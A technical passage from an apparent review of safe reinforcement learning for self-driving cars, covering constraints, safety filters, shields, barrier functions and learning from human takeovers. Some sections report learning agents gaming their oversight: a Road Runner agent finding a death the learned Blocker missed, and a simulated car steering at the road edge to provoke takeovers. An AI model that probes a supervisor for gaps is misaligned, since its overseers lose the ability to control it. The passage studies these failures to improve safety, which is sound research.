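The constraint made training safer in all six tasks, though by only one percentage point in one of them. In testing, it helped in three tasks and hurt in the other three. Even in its best training result, on the two-lane road, the car collided in about one episode out of ten. Training lasted 500,000 steps with at most 320 steps per episode, so the car must have collided at least about 160 times there.

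The training figures may be unreliable. A car that crashed in every training episode of the merging task later merged without a collision in 97.3% of tests, which is hard to explain by exploration alone. Yan and colleagues also label the training measure as a collision-free rate in one place and a number of collisions in another, although its values lie between 0 and 1, which fits only a rate.

The constrained cars in this experiment crashed while learning because of how the framework is defined. The constraint applies to the policy that training should end with, and, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge, the framework provides no way to stay within the limit before then. In a Lagrangian method, the multiplier rises only after the car has exceeded its budget. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024) reports that CPO needed about 1.5 million training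 steps to satisfy the constraints on three Safety Gym tasks with extra obstacles. At ten decisions a second, that would be about 42 hours of driving over the safety limit.

The limit also applies only to the average cost across drives, even for a finished policy. A car that crashes on every icy drive but never on a dry one meets a limit of 0.1 if one drive in ten is icy. If the program discounts costs like rewards, using the discount from section 1's example, a collision 30 seconds into the drive counts as only 5% of a collision. A suitable value of d also depends on the task. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) uses a limit of 25 on two Safety Gym tasks, which may be reasonable for a small robot among obstacles but would be far too high for collisions on a road.

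### Limits on each state

One approach is to require that in every state s, the expected future cost Q_C(s, a) of the chosen action a stays below a threshold. Safe driving on a dry road then can't make up for a crash on an icy one. The program still has to learn Q_C from experience, so early in training its estimates may be badly wrong for states the car has rarely visited.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, combine a limit on whole drives with one on the next few steps. They define dangerous states by rules on speed, time to collision and heading. A second network then learns to output a positive number B if the car's next five steps include a dangerous state, and zero or less if they don't. The Lagrangian has two multipliers:

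L = J_R − λ_long (J_C − b) − λ_short B

where b is the limit on the average cost of a drive. Hu and colleagues don't report its value.

The cars trained for ten million steps in the MetaDrive simulator, on 20 random road layouts with traffic, cones and accident scenes, and were tested on 20 new layouts. Each collision or lane departure counted as one safety violation.

| Training method | Drives that reached the destination | Average cost per drive |
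|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 71% | 15.25 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 63% | 2.56 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 27% | 1.57 |
| Feasible Actor-Critic (limits per state) | 68% | 3.29 |
| Exact Penalty Optimization (limits per state) | 73% | 4.29 |
| Hu and colleagues' method | 91% | 1.31 |

The Lagrangian constraint reduced PPO's cost by more than 80%, which is much stronger evidence for constraints than the junction experiment provides. However, the TRPO car, which had a low cost, reached its destination in barely a quarter of drives. A car can meet any limit on collisions by staying parked, so a constraint can produce the same timidity as a large penalty.

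Both earlier methods that set limits per state had higher costs here than the Lagrangian methods, which limit only the average, although more of their drives reached the destination. Hu and colleagues did much better by adding the five-step check to a constraint on the whole drive. They built their method on PPO, so comparing it with the Lagrangian PPO car gives a rough idea of the check's effect. The cost was about half as high, and the share of drives that reached the destination rose from 63% to 91%.

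A cost of 1.31 still means more than one collision or lane departure per drive on average. A drive counts as successful if the car arrives, even if it hit something on the way. In a separate test at intersections, all 50 drives counted as successes, but they included 32 collisions and lane departures in total, an average cost of 0.64.

Hu and colleagues designed the five-step check to make training safer. They report that the cost fell quickly during training, but they don't give the total number of training collisions. The check enters the objective as a penalty, so it discourages dangerous actions but does not block them. At ten decisions a second, five steps would cover only half a second, although the rule on time to collision gives some earlier warning.

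### Limits on the worst drives

Another approach still limits the cost of whole drives, but averages it over only the worst ones. *Conditional value at risk* is the average cost of the worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 5%. Suppose 95 of 100 drives have no collisions and the other five have two each. The average over all drives is 0.1 collisions, which meets the limit in the earlier example, but the average over the worst 5% is 2, which is 20 times the limit.

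A limit on the worst drives would catch a car that crashes whenever the road is icy, but none of the four driving experiments tested such a limit. It also relies on less data, since a program that uses the worst 5% of drives learns about the limit from only one drive in 20. If crashes happen once in 1,000 drives, even the worst 5% consists almost entirely of drives without a crash. Bad drives also still have to happen before the program can measure them.

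*Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* presents CERL, the only method discussed here that stayed within its cost limit throughout training. CERL learns a model of the environment, including how uncertain that model is, and applies a penalty that grows steeply as the expected cost approaches the limit. On the three Safety Gym tasks it stayed safe from the start and outperformed CPO after five million steps, though on one task staying safe lowered the reward. The tests used Safety Gym's simplest robot, a point that can only turn and move forwards or backwards. A car in traffic would need a model that also predicts what other drivers will do.

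## Can a separate check block a dangerous action before the car takes it?

A safety filter sits between the policy and the car's controls. It predicts what each proposed action would lead to and blocks those it predicts are dangerous. The hand-written planner of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues in section 3 did this for whole paths. Unlike a penalty or a constraint, a filter can work from the first episode, while the policy is still close to random. In the driving experiments below, filtered cars trained without causing a collision. But all that training took place in simulators or recorded traffic, and the result depends on how well the filter predicts other road users. Some of the cars also became dangerous after researchers removed the filter.

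### Three ways to filter an action

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes filters using a safety function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if the check has verified action a as safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The function may reject a safe action, but it must never accept a dangerous one. Like the fallback check in section 4, it must also accept an action only if the car will still have a safe action available afterwards.

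Suppose a policy brakes with probability 0.2, holds its speed with probability 0.5 and accelerates with probability 0.3, and the check rejects accelerating. *Action masking* removes that option before the policy chooses, and scales up the other probabilities so that they add up to 1:

π_safe(a|s) = φ(s, a) π(a|s) / Σ φ(s, a′) π(a′|s)

where the sum covers all the actions a′. The car now brakes with probability 0.29 and holds its speed with probability 0.71. A DQN has estimates instead of probabilities, so it takes the safe action with the best estimate, and draws its random exploratory actions from the safe ones. Its learning update has to change as well. The term maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) must cover only the safe actions in the next state, or the estimate will count on a move that the filter is going to block.

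*Action replacement* lets the policy select any action, then substitutes a safe one if the check rejects it. The substitute can be a random safe action or a fixed fallback, such as braking in the lane.

*Action projection* replaces a rejected command with the nearest safe one, which suits continuous controls. If the highest safe acceleration is −1.5 m/s² and the policy outputs +1 m/s², the command becomes −1.5 m/s².

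### Masking moves at a junction

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura at the Honda Research Institute trained a DQN to turn at a junction without signs. The car starts from a standstill and can either wait or accelerate at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 m/s².

The filter predicts the positions of other vehicles by assuming that they will keep their present speed, and puts a margin around each predicted position. The margin starts at 2 m, to allow for detection errors, and grows with the square of the time ahead. The error from a driver's acceleration grows the same way. A driver who accelerates at 2 m/s² is 1 m ahead of the prediction after one second and 16 m ahead after four. Isele and colleagues fitted the curve to measured errors and aimed for a margin of six standard deviations. For each acceleration the learning car could choose, the filter compares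 the car's predicted position with those of the other vehicles, step by step, until the turn is complete. If the regions overlap at any step, the filter rules out that acceleration. If no acceleration is left, the car waits.

Such a filter could drive the car alone by waiting until it predicts no collision and then going. The network can only improve on this by choosing better among the safe moments. Isele and colleagues tried two rewards. One gives 1 point for completing the turn and deducts 0.1 for every time step in which another vehicle brakes. The other gives 0.1(d − 10) points, where d is the car's smallest distance from another vehicle in metres, capped at 50. A car that doesn't finish the turn within 20 seconds of its first safe opportunity gets a timeout penalty of −1, −5 or −10 instead.

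Each network trained on 20,000 runs in the SUMO traffic simulator, and Isele and colleagues recorded no collisions during training. The mask must have prevented them, because the network's early choices were close to random. The network learned to leave more room. With the distance reward, the cluster of turns with less than 10 m to spare disappeared after about 7,000 runs, and distances of around 20 m became more common.

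They then evaluated the policies over 1,000 trials, measuring distance and braking. Each network did best on the objective it was trained for. This makes sense because the middle of a gap between two cars maximises distance, while being at the front means the car behind needn't brake. When traffic was sparse, the network trained for distance often waited a little past the first safe moment, but it was more likely to go at once in dense traffic. Learning did help here, since the networks did much better than a rule-based driver with a wider fixed margin.

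A car that waits for a better gap can also time out without going, and timeouts became more common during training. The size of the timeout penalty affects how patient the car should be. In a made-up example, going now leaves a 15 m gap and earns 0.5 points, while waiting is equally likely to lead to a 30 m gap, worth 2 points, or a timeout. With a penalty of −1, waiting is worth 0.5 points on average, the same as going. With a penalty of −10, waiting is worth −4, so the car should take the smaller gap. Isele and colleagues warn that a very large penalty can harm learning by causing very large changes to the network.

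Isele and colleagues also tested the distance-trained network on a real car, using data from left turns at a T-junction in Mountain View, California. Six lidar sensors and three radars supplied the positions of other vehicles. The car did not learn on the road, and they do not report how many turns, collisions or interventions there were, so the test shows little more than that the system could run on real sensor data.

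### How strong is the guarantee?

Isele and colleagues support their margin with Chebyshev's inequality, which holds whatever the shape of the distribution, as long as it has a finite variance. If τ is a vehicle's path, E(τ) its expected path and σ the standard deviation, then

P( |τ − E(τ)| ≥ kσ ) ≤ 1/k²

They halve this limit from 1/k² to 1/(2k²), because only errors in one direction bring the vehicle closer to the learning car. Halving is valid if errors in both directions are equally likely. Without that assumption, the one-sided limit is 1/(1 + k²), which is barely lower than 1/k². At six standard deviations, the limit is 1.4% with the assumption and 2.7% without it. With several vehicles, their limits add up.

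A limit of 1.4% would allow one other vehicle to leave its margin in almost 280 of 20,000 runs. The true rate may be far lower, since Chebyshev's inequality gives only an upper limit. But the inequality can't explain why there were no collisions in training. Section 9 discusses how much a collision-free training record proves.

The guarantee also assumes that other drivers are not adversarial. In a worked example, Isele and colleagues take a margin of 15 m and split the variation in a vehicle's path into 4 m from the driver's own control and 3 m from random noise (both standard deviations). If the driver moves 8 m out of the way, the noise has to reach 23 m, or 7.7 standard deviations, before the vehicle leaves the margin, and the probability of that is at most about 0.9%. If the driver instead moves 8 m towards the learning car, 7 m of noise is enough, and the limit rises to about 9%. This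 can happen even if the driver isn't hostile, for example if she speeds up to get past before the learning car pulls out.

### Shields

Unlike the junction filter, which makes a new prediction at every step, a *shield* relies on a program that works out beforehand which actions are safe in which states. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues start from an *abstraction* and a rule in temporal logic, the notation section 4 used for the stop sign. The abstraction is a simplified model with a finite number of states that covers everything the environment might do.

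Their program combines the rule and the abstraction into a game. At each turn the environment chooses what happens and the car chooses an action, and the car loses if it breaks the rule. The program finds every state from which the car can avoid losing no matter what the environment does. The shield then allows only actions that keep the car within these states. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks no more actions than it has to, given the abstraction.

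One example is a shield for a 100-litre water tank. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, the outflow may be zero, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the tank could overflow before the valve is allowed to close. The same calculation would make a car brake long before it reaches a cliff.

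A shield can act before the policy chooses, by masking unsafe actions, or afterward, by replacing an unsafe choice with a safe one. If the shield acts afterward, the policy can submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield carries out the first safe one. The designer has to decide what the policy should learn about the actions that the shield rejected. If each one brings a penalty, the policy learns to avoid them, but nothing guarantees that it will avoid all of them. If they earn the same reward as the safe action that replaced them, the policy has no reason to avoid them. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in either case.

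Their driving test is very simple. A DQN steers a car clockwise around a block on a map of 480 by 480 pixels, and the shield receives a signal when a wall is less than 60 pixels away on some side. The car moves 3 pixels and can turn 7.5 degrees per step, so its tightest turn has a radius of about 23 pixels, which leaves plenty of room to turn away from a wall. Their program computed the shield in 2 seconds. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In a separate grid test, a shield also kept a robot from hitting a moving opponent, but the opponent circled the centre of the grid and the researchers gave the program an exact model of its behaviour.

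Traffic is much harder to model this way. If each of ten vehicles can be in 100 positions at 10 speeds, there are 10³⁰ combinations. The proof also covers only environment behavior that the abstraction allows. If the environment does anything else, the car wins the game by definition, so the shield provides no guarantee from then on.

### Lane changes in recorded motorway traffic

Reachable sets (section 4) avoid the need to list every state in advance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (2020), Krasowski, Wang and Althoff used them to mask lane changes in highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They replaced a vehicle in each recording with the learning car and set that vehicle's final position as the goal. A typical scenario lasts about 12.5 seconds.

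The policy can change lanes to the left or right, or stay in its lane. For each option, a planner produces a path lasting up to 2.7 seconds, and the program checks this path against the reachable sets of the surrounding vehicles. To check that the path ends in an invariably safe state, the program also adds an emergency stop, which the car never carries out, to the end. If every path fails, a cruise controller that has been proved safe takes over.

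The researchers trained two kinds of network, each with and without this filter, then tested all four cars with the filter on and off. Each range in the table covers the results for the two kinds of network.

| Training | Testing | Collisions caused by the car | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without filter | Without filter | 0.8–1.3% | 95–97% |
| Without filter | With filter | 0% | 87% |
| With filter | With filter | 0% | 75–87% |
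| With filter | Without filter | 23–27% | 25% and 62% lower than for cars trained without it |

The filtered cars caused no collisions during training either. Krasowski and colleagues left out collisions that the learning car didn't cause, such as being hit from behind, because the recorded vehicles can't react to it. That is reasonable, but it means the experiment can't show whether a cautious car would provoke such collisions in real traffic.

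The bottom row shows that cars trained behind the filter could not drive safely without it. They had never been in a dangerous situation, so they had never learned to get out of one. A mask also stops the policy from trying a blocked action, so training cannot make that action less likely.

Using the filter during simulator training did not produce a better car in this study. Cars that trained without the filter and had it added afterwards reached the goal at least as often as cars that trained with it, and had no collisions. Training with the filter took a third as many steps, but each step took about 49 times as long to compute, so training took 16 times as long overall. The case for filtering during training is therefore much stronger when a real car is doing the learning.

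Krasowski and colleagues also report that the filtered cars never broke the safe distance, whereas the human drivers in the recordings did. But they use a short safe distance, which assumes that the rear car responds in 0.32 seconds and that both vehicles can brake at 11.5 m/s². When both are travelling at 30 m/s, this distance is 9.6 m, compared with 102.8 m under the assumptions in section 4. If the rear car can brake at only 7 m/s², it needs about 35 m.

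The same group later extended the idea to city streets in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, whose filter checks lane changes and intersection crossings. Wang and Althoff describe a filter that keeps a fail-safe path ready while it checks the policy's planned path, and they compare it with a filter based on barrier functions.

### Barrier functions

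A mask needs a list of actions, but a car's brakes and accelerator accept any value within a range. The filter can limit such commands with a *barrier function* h, which is positive or zero in the states where the car is allowed to be and negative elsewhere. The filter restricts how fast a command may make h fall, and the maximum rate shrinks as h approaches zero.

Suppose a car has to stay at least two seconds behind the vehicle ahead, so that

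h = gap − 2v

where v is the car's speed. The filter requires the rate of change of h to be at least −0.5h. The gap changes at a rate of v_front − v, and accelerating at a changes 2v at a rate of 2a, so the condition is

(v_front − v) − 2a ≥ −0.5h

Take a car at 20 m/s that is 44 m behind a vehicle at 15 m/s. Then h = 44 − 40 = 4, and the condition becomes −5 − 2a ≥ −2, or a ≤ −1.5 m/s². If the policy requests +1, the filter overrides it and brakes at 1.5 m/s². At other distances, with the same speeds, the limit changes:

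| Gap | h | Highest acceleration allowed | What a request for +1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 | +7.5 m/s² | +1 m/s² |
| 54 m | 14 | +1.0 m/s² | +1 m/s² |
| 44 m | 4 | −1.5 m/s² | −1.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −2.5 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² |

The allowance of −0.5h makes the filter usable. If h were never allowed to fall, the car would have to brake at 2.5 m/s² even with a gap of 80 m. With the allowance, if the car always accelerates as much as the filter permits, h shrinks by about 39% each second but never reaches zero.

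*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea in discrete steps. After each step, h must be at least (1 − η) times its previous value, where η is between 0 and 1. At ten steps a second, η = 0.05 roughly matches the example. At every step, the program looks for the smallest correction to the policy's command that meets this condition. This is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve quickly.

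The test used a simulated line of five cars, in which the program controlled the acceleration of the fourth. The reward favoured saving fuel and keeping 3 m from the neighbouring cars, and the barrier function enforced a minimum of 2 m. Without the filter, TRPO and DDPG had collisions in almost all trials, even late in training. With the filter, neither came closer than 2 m to another car, even though DDPG never learned to drive well with or without it. This is strong evidence that a filter can protect a car whose policy is poor, though the task was easy in other ways. The road was straight, and the car received every other car's position, speed and acceleration by radio. The 2 m minimum would also be unsafe at motorway speeds.

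Cheng and colleagues also assume that somebody has supplied a barrier function that the car can always obey. The car can't always obey the one in the example. Suppose h is 0 and the vehicle ahead hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once. At 20 m/s, the condition now requires braking at 10 m/s², but a car may be limited to 7 m/s². When no command meets the condition, Cheng and colleagues' program selects the one that violates it least. The car would still stop in time from 20 m/s, since it needs 29 m and has 40 m, but not from 30 m/s, where it needs 64 m and has only 60 m. According to Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, finding a suitable barrier function is especially difficult when the obstacles move.

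### When the model is uncertain

All these filters need a model of what an action will do, and early in training that model may be poor. Cheng and colleagues start with a crude model of the car and learn its error from driving data. They use a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that gives a range of uncertainty with each estimate, and the filter uses the worst case within this range. If the estimated rate of change of h in the example is accurate only to within 1 m/s, the limit drops from −1.5 to −2 m/s². As more data narrow the range, the filter can permit more actions.

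However, the range can be wrong. Cheng and colleagues mention that two standard deviations give 95% confidence. If that applied separately to each estimate, and a car made ten decisions a second, the true value would fall outside the range about once every two seconds. A margin this narrow might be acceptable when the car has plenty of room, but not when it is close to the limit.

Another approach uses several possible models. Krasowski and colleagues describe a method by Fulton and Platzer that is provably safe as long as one of the supplied models is correct at all times. A monitor compares each model with what happens. The method only helps if somebody thought of the right model beforehand.

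A filter can also use probabilities, as Rieder and colleagues' method in section 4 does. This avoids treating every conceivable event as equally important, but the designer has to decide how much risk to accept, and small risks add up. If every decision carried an independent one in 100,000 risk of a crash, a car making ten decisions a second would have about a 30% chance of crashing within an hour.

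### What a filter does to learning

Each type of filter changes the experience a policy learns from in a different way. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small drone that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms with ten training runs each. All three filters prevented every safety violation, while the unfiltered policies still had some after they had stopped improving. On the drone task, replacement gave the highest average reward and intervened much less often than projection.

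A weakness of projection is that it can keep the car near the edge of the safe set, where few commands remain. In the car-following example, a policy that repeatedly outputs +1 always ends up exactly at the limit, and therefore close to that edge. Small numerical errors can then leave the program with no solution. The first policy in Cheng and colleagues' pendulum test also stayed near the edge of the safe region. Krasowski and colleagues recommend projection mainly to designers who already have a barrier function or a similar formula.

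There is little evidence on which filter is best for driving. Krasowski and colleagues report that Brosowsky and colleagues found agents learned cruise control slightly faster with masking than with projection. Wang found that agents reached the goal more often with projection than with masking, but the masked agent had only three actions to choose from, which may explain the difference.

How the policy learns from an intervention seems to matter at least as much. Suppose the policy requests an acceleration of +1 and the filter brakes at −1.5 instead. The program can record the outcome under +1, which teaches the policy that its request worked well. It can record the outcome under −1.5, which is accurate but disrupts algorithms such as PPO, which are designed to learn from the policy's own choices. Or it can record +1 and subtract a penalty for the intervention. On the drone task, the penalty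 gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection, and it also beat the average of the unfiltered policies.

This kind of penalty avoids the main problem from section 3, because the policy can learn that an action is dangerous without crashing. However, a car that loses points whenever the filter steps in may learn to stay away from any situation where that could happen, including every busy junction.

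Cheng and colleagues instead train a second network after each round to learn the filter's past corrections, and the program adds its output to the policy's next command. If the filter has repeatedly changed +1 to −1.5, the second network learns a correction of −2.5, so the combined command starts the next round close to −1.5. In the pendulum test, the filter no longer had to intervene by the end of training. This suggests that a policy need not depend on its filter forever, but a pendulum test is not enough evidence to justify removing the filter from a car.

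### Too cautious or too trusting

Allowing for everything other people might do can leave a car hardly any room to drive, as with the pedestrian in section 4. In the motorway experiment, the filtered cars drove at about the same average speed as the human drivers but reached the goal less often than unfiltered cars. They were especially cautious in dense traffic, where the predicted areas left little free road. A human driver who wants to merge may edge over to see whether somebody makes room, but a filter based on reachable sets blocks that move until there is already room.

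Smaller predicted areas give the car more freedom, but other road users are more likely to leave them. In the motorway filter, the size of these areas depends on the physical limits the designer assumes for other vehicles. If the assumed maximum acceleration is too low, a car that exceeds it can reach a place the filter treats as empty.

The filter also has to detect other road users before it can predict what they will do. Isele and colleagues' simulated car can detect traffic up to 100 m away. At its slowest acceleration, 0.5 m/s², the car would take about 9 seconds to follow a 20 m path through the junction. In that time, a vehicle travelling at the simulation's speed limit of 13.4 m/s covers 120 m. A vehicle that was out of range when the filter approved the turn could therefore arrive before the car has cleared the junction. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues require that the car's perception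 be verified too, so that its errors stay within known limits.

A missed vehicle is a serious problem for a car that relies on its filter, because a policy trained with the filter on, like those in the motorway experiment, may never have learned to avoid collisions itself. If a car is trained only in simulation, it therefore seems better to leave the filter off there, so that the policy encounters dangerous situations, and add it before the car drives on a road.

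## Can a car learn safely on a real road?

A full-sized car has learned to follow a lane on a real road in a quarter of an hour. It drove at no more than 10 km/h, on a private road, with a driver ready to take over, and these conditions were the main reason it stayed safe. Researchers have since found better ways to learn from a driver's takeovers, but they have tested these methods on cars mainly in simulators, where the cars still crashed dozens of times during training.

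### Fifteen minutes on a private road

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Alex Kendall and colleagues used a 250 m road and a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric car that weighs 500 kg. The car had one camera on its roof, and all the computing ran on board. DDPG set the steering and a target speed from the camera image, the car's speed and its steering angle.

An episode ended when the car exceeded 10 km/h or the driver took over by touching the steering, brake or accelerator or pressing the emergency stop. The reward at each step was forward speed, so the return roughly measured how far the car got before the driver stepped in. The car needed no map or measurement of its position in the lane, which a simulator such as TORCS provides. After each episode, the driver returned the car to the middle of the lane while the computer updated the networks, which took about 25 seconds.

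| Policy | Training | Takeovers in the test | Distance per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | None | 34 | 7.35 m |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | None | 11 | 22.7 m |
| DDPG with raw camera images | 35 episodes, 298.8 m, 37 minutes | 1 | 143.2 m |
| DDPG with compressed images | 11 episodes, 195.5 m, 15 minutes | 0 | No takeover |

The compressed images came from a *variational autoencoder*, a network that reduces an image to a short list of numbers from which it can roughly rebuild the original. It learned this from five episodes of random driving. Compression had made little difference in a simulator, and Kendall and colleagues think it helped on the road because real scenes are visually more complex.

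The better car trained over a total distance shorter than the route, so it must have driven part of the road successfully without having practised there. Driving 195.5 m at 10 km/h takes only 70 seconds, so much of the 15 minutes was probably spent on updates and moving the car back into position.

These are the best results for each method, though, and nobody knows from them how often a repeat would fail. The 143.2 m looks like the distance the car covered before its one takeover, which makes it a single observation, not an average. The 15 minutes also leave out the earlier work in a simulator, where the researchers tuned the learning rate, the number of updates and the rule for ending an episode. They found there that ending episodes early led to a better policy. El Sallab and colleagues had expected this in section 2 but did not test it. (Kendall and colleagues give no figures for it either.)

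The car learned nothing about traffic. When somebody else wanted to use the road, the driver could cancel the episode, and the program restored the network to its state before the episode began. Discarding these episodes makes sense for lane following, but it removes moving hazards from the training.

The settings also suited a slow car. With a discount of 0.9 and ten decisions a second, a reward three seconds away counts for about 4% of an immediate one. A car at 10 km/h can stop in 0.4 seconds, so it hardly needs to look that far ahead. A car at 20 m/s needs 2.9 seconds to stop, so with this discount it would give almost no weight to a collision it could still avoid.

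### Noise that the driver can anticipate

Section 1 mentioned that the driver's comfort limited how strongly the car could explore. The noise that the program added to each action followed the rule

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + θ(μ − xₜ) + σεₜ

where x is the noise, μ the value it returns to, θ how quickly it returns, and σ the size of each new random push ε. The best settings in the simulator were θ = 0.6 and σ = 0.4, on a scale where full steering lock is 1. If μ is 0, a push shrinks to 40% of its size by the next step, and the typical size of the noise (its standard deviation) is about 0.44. With θ = 0.1, a push would keep 90% of its size from one step to the next, and the typical size would be 0.92, which is nearly full lock.

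Larger, longer-lasting noise takes the car into more situations, so it learns more. But the driver has to judge whether a swerve is about to fade or will run the car off the road. Kendall and colleagues found that weaker noise that fades quickly is easier to anticipate, and they adjusted the settings again for the real car. A driver who can't anticipate the swerves will probably take over either too late or so early that the episode ends before the car has learned much.

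Once the car drives well, it has the opposite problem, because it seldom makes the mistakes it learns from. At the start, an episode ended every 18 m on average, and the car learned something each time. If it needed help only once in 1,000 km, it would have to drive for 20 hours at 50 km/h to get one such lesson. This is a milder form of the rare-crash problem in section 3, since takeovers are more common than crashes. Kendall and colleagues expect a car that drives better than people to need a different reward.

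Their reward also does not distinguish between actions the driver tolerates. If the driver does not step in, passing a cyclist with 30 cm to spare earns as much as passing with 2 m. The researchers also point out that a car free to choose its route could avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right across traffic in Britain.

### Learning from what the driver does

When the driver took over, Kendall and colleagues' car learned only that the episode had ended, and did not learn from how the driver rescued it. Other methods use takeovers to train a model to replace the supervisor, or use the driver's actions as examples for the car to learn from.

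Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, took the first approach, using Atari games rather than driving. A person watched every frame for about 4.5 hours and blocked any action that would cause a catastrophe. The program replaced each blocked action with a safe one and gave the learner a penalty. The researchers then trained a second network, the *Blocker*, on the person's decisions. It took over from the person and stayed on permanently.

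In Pong, a catastrophe meant moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and the person's session contained about 120 examples. The learner then mastered the game without any catastrophes, and it had none in Space Invaders either. An unsupervised learner had more than 10,000 in each game.

Road Runner was harder. The catastrophe to avoid was dying on the first level, but the learner could score more by dying there at the right moment and repeating the level. After 16 million frames, it found a way of dying in the top right corner of the screen that an early version of the Blocker did not recognise. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the Blocker's training examples and retrained it, which cut deaths by a factor of 20. The final rate was one death per 10,000 frames, compared with one per 200 without supervision.

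So the Blocker's mistakes were not random, because a policy that gains reward from an action will keep trying variants of it until the Blocker fails to stop one. A car that saves time by cutting in front of others could likewise try different ways of cutting in until a learned supervisor misses one.

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, took the second approach. Their method, HACO, gives the car no reward at all. A person sits at a steering wheel in front of a driving simulator and takes over by pressing a paddle. During a takeover, training lowers the estimated value of the action the car wanted to take, aₙ, and raises that of the person's action, a_h, by minimising

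I · [ Q(s, aₙ) − Q(s, a_h) ]

where I is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. The policy also earns credit for varying its actions while the person lets it drive, and pays a cost when it triggers a takeover.

Without the last part, the car learned to drive straight at the edge of the road, because that made the person take over, and the person's actions had high values.

The size of the cost matters too, because people react late. Suppose the car drifts left, notices, and starts to steer right just before the person grabs the wheel. A fixed cost would punish the correction. When Li and colleagues tried a fixed cost of 1, the car learned not to move. They therefore used

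C = 1 − cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two actions, each treated as an arrow with a steering part and an acceleration part. If both the car and the person steer right and brake in similar proportions, the cost is close to 0, and if they do the opposite of each other it is 2. The formula ignores how hard each one acts, though. If the person brakes fully and the car had chosen to brake a tenth as hard, with no steering, the cost is 0. Only the comparison of Q values then favours the harder braking.

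*Proxy value propagation* (PVP) simplifies this. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, set a target value of +1 for the person's action and −1 for the action it overrode, and spread these values to other moments with the usual Q-learning update, minus the reward. Training minimises the sum of

[ Q(s, a_h) − 1 ]² + [ Q(s, aₙ) + 1 ]²

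over the takeovers and

[ Q(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]²

over all driving. If γ is 0.99, an action ten steps before a state worth +1 receives a value of about 0.90, so the car can learn from stretches in which nobody took over.

One drawback is that the step just before a takeover inherits the person's +1, because the formula uses the best action in the next state. Training therefore penalizes the car for the action the person overrode, but not for the earlier actions that led to the trouble.

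### How many crashes did the supervisor prevent?

Both teams tested their methods with real people but simulated cars, mainly in MetaDrive. They report how many steps the person drove, not how many times the person took over. In the table, HG-DAgger and IWR are earlier methods that imitate the person's driving. SAC is the actor-critic method from section 5, used here with an ordinary crash penalty and no supervisor.

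| Method | Training steps | Share driven by the person | Crashes in training | Crashes per 1,000 steps | Test drives completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1,000,000 | 0% | 2,768 | 2.8 | 82% |
| HACO, original test | 30,000 | 28% | 30 | 1.0 | 83% |
| HACO, repeated by Peng and colleagues | 40,000 | 48% | 130 | 3.3 | 14% |
| HG-DAgger | 51,000 | 76% | 56 | 1.1 | 5% |
| IWR | 45,000 | 79% | 52 | 1.2 | 47% |
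| PVP | 40,000 | 37% | 77 | 1.9 | 86% |

HACO had about a hundredth as many crashes as SAC in its original test. Most of that improvement came from learning in 33 times fewer steps, since crashes per step fell by less than two thirds. The per-step comparison slightly favors SAC, because its rate includes long stretches late in training when it drove fairly well, whereas the supervised cars were at an early stage of learning throughout. On a real road, the total number of crashes matters most, and training for fewer steps gives a car far fewer chances to hurt somebody.

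But 30 crashes in a session of about 50 minutes is still about one every 100 seconds, even with a person's hands on the wheel. The scenes were deliberately difficult, with traffic, cones and warning triangles, and the person knew that nobody could get hurt. A driver in a real car would presumably take over sooner, which would reduce both crashes and exploration.

PVP needed only about 40% as much human driving as HG-DAgger and IWR and produced a much better driver, but its car crashed more often during training. After training, the car still crashed an average of 0.9 times per test drive, compared with 0.8 for HACO in its original test.

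HACO completed 83% of test drives in one laboratory and 14% in the other. The supervisor used a steering wheel in the first test and a keyboard in the second, which may explain part of the gap. The second result also seems to come from a single run. The difference suggests, at least, that the outcome depends heavily on who is supervising and with what controls.

How the person intervenes also matters. When supervisors in the HACO experiments took over less often but for longer, the car completed only 40% of its test drives. The trained HACO cars also drove too cautiously, often yielding at junctions, because people usually intervene by slowing the car down.

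### Learning from recordings

A car could avoid exploring altogether by learning from recorded driving. The policy doesn't drive until it is fully trained, so nobody has to take over from it during training. The finished policy can still be dangerous in situations that the recordings don't contain.

This happens because the Q-learning update uses the highest estimated value of any action in the next state, including actions that no recorded driver took there. Suppose that steering sharply left in some bend is really worth −5, but the recordings never show it and the network estimates 8. Training treats the 8 as correct and passes it back to earlier states. A car learning only from recordings never tries the manoeuvre, so it can't correct the estimate as an exploring car would.

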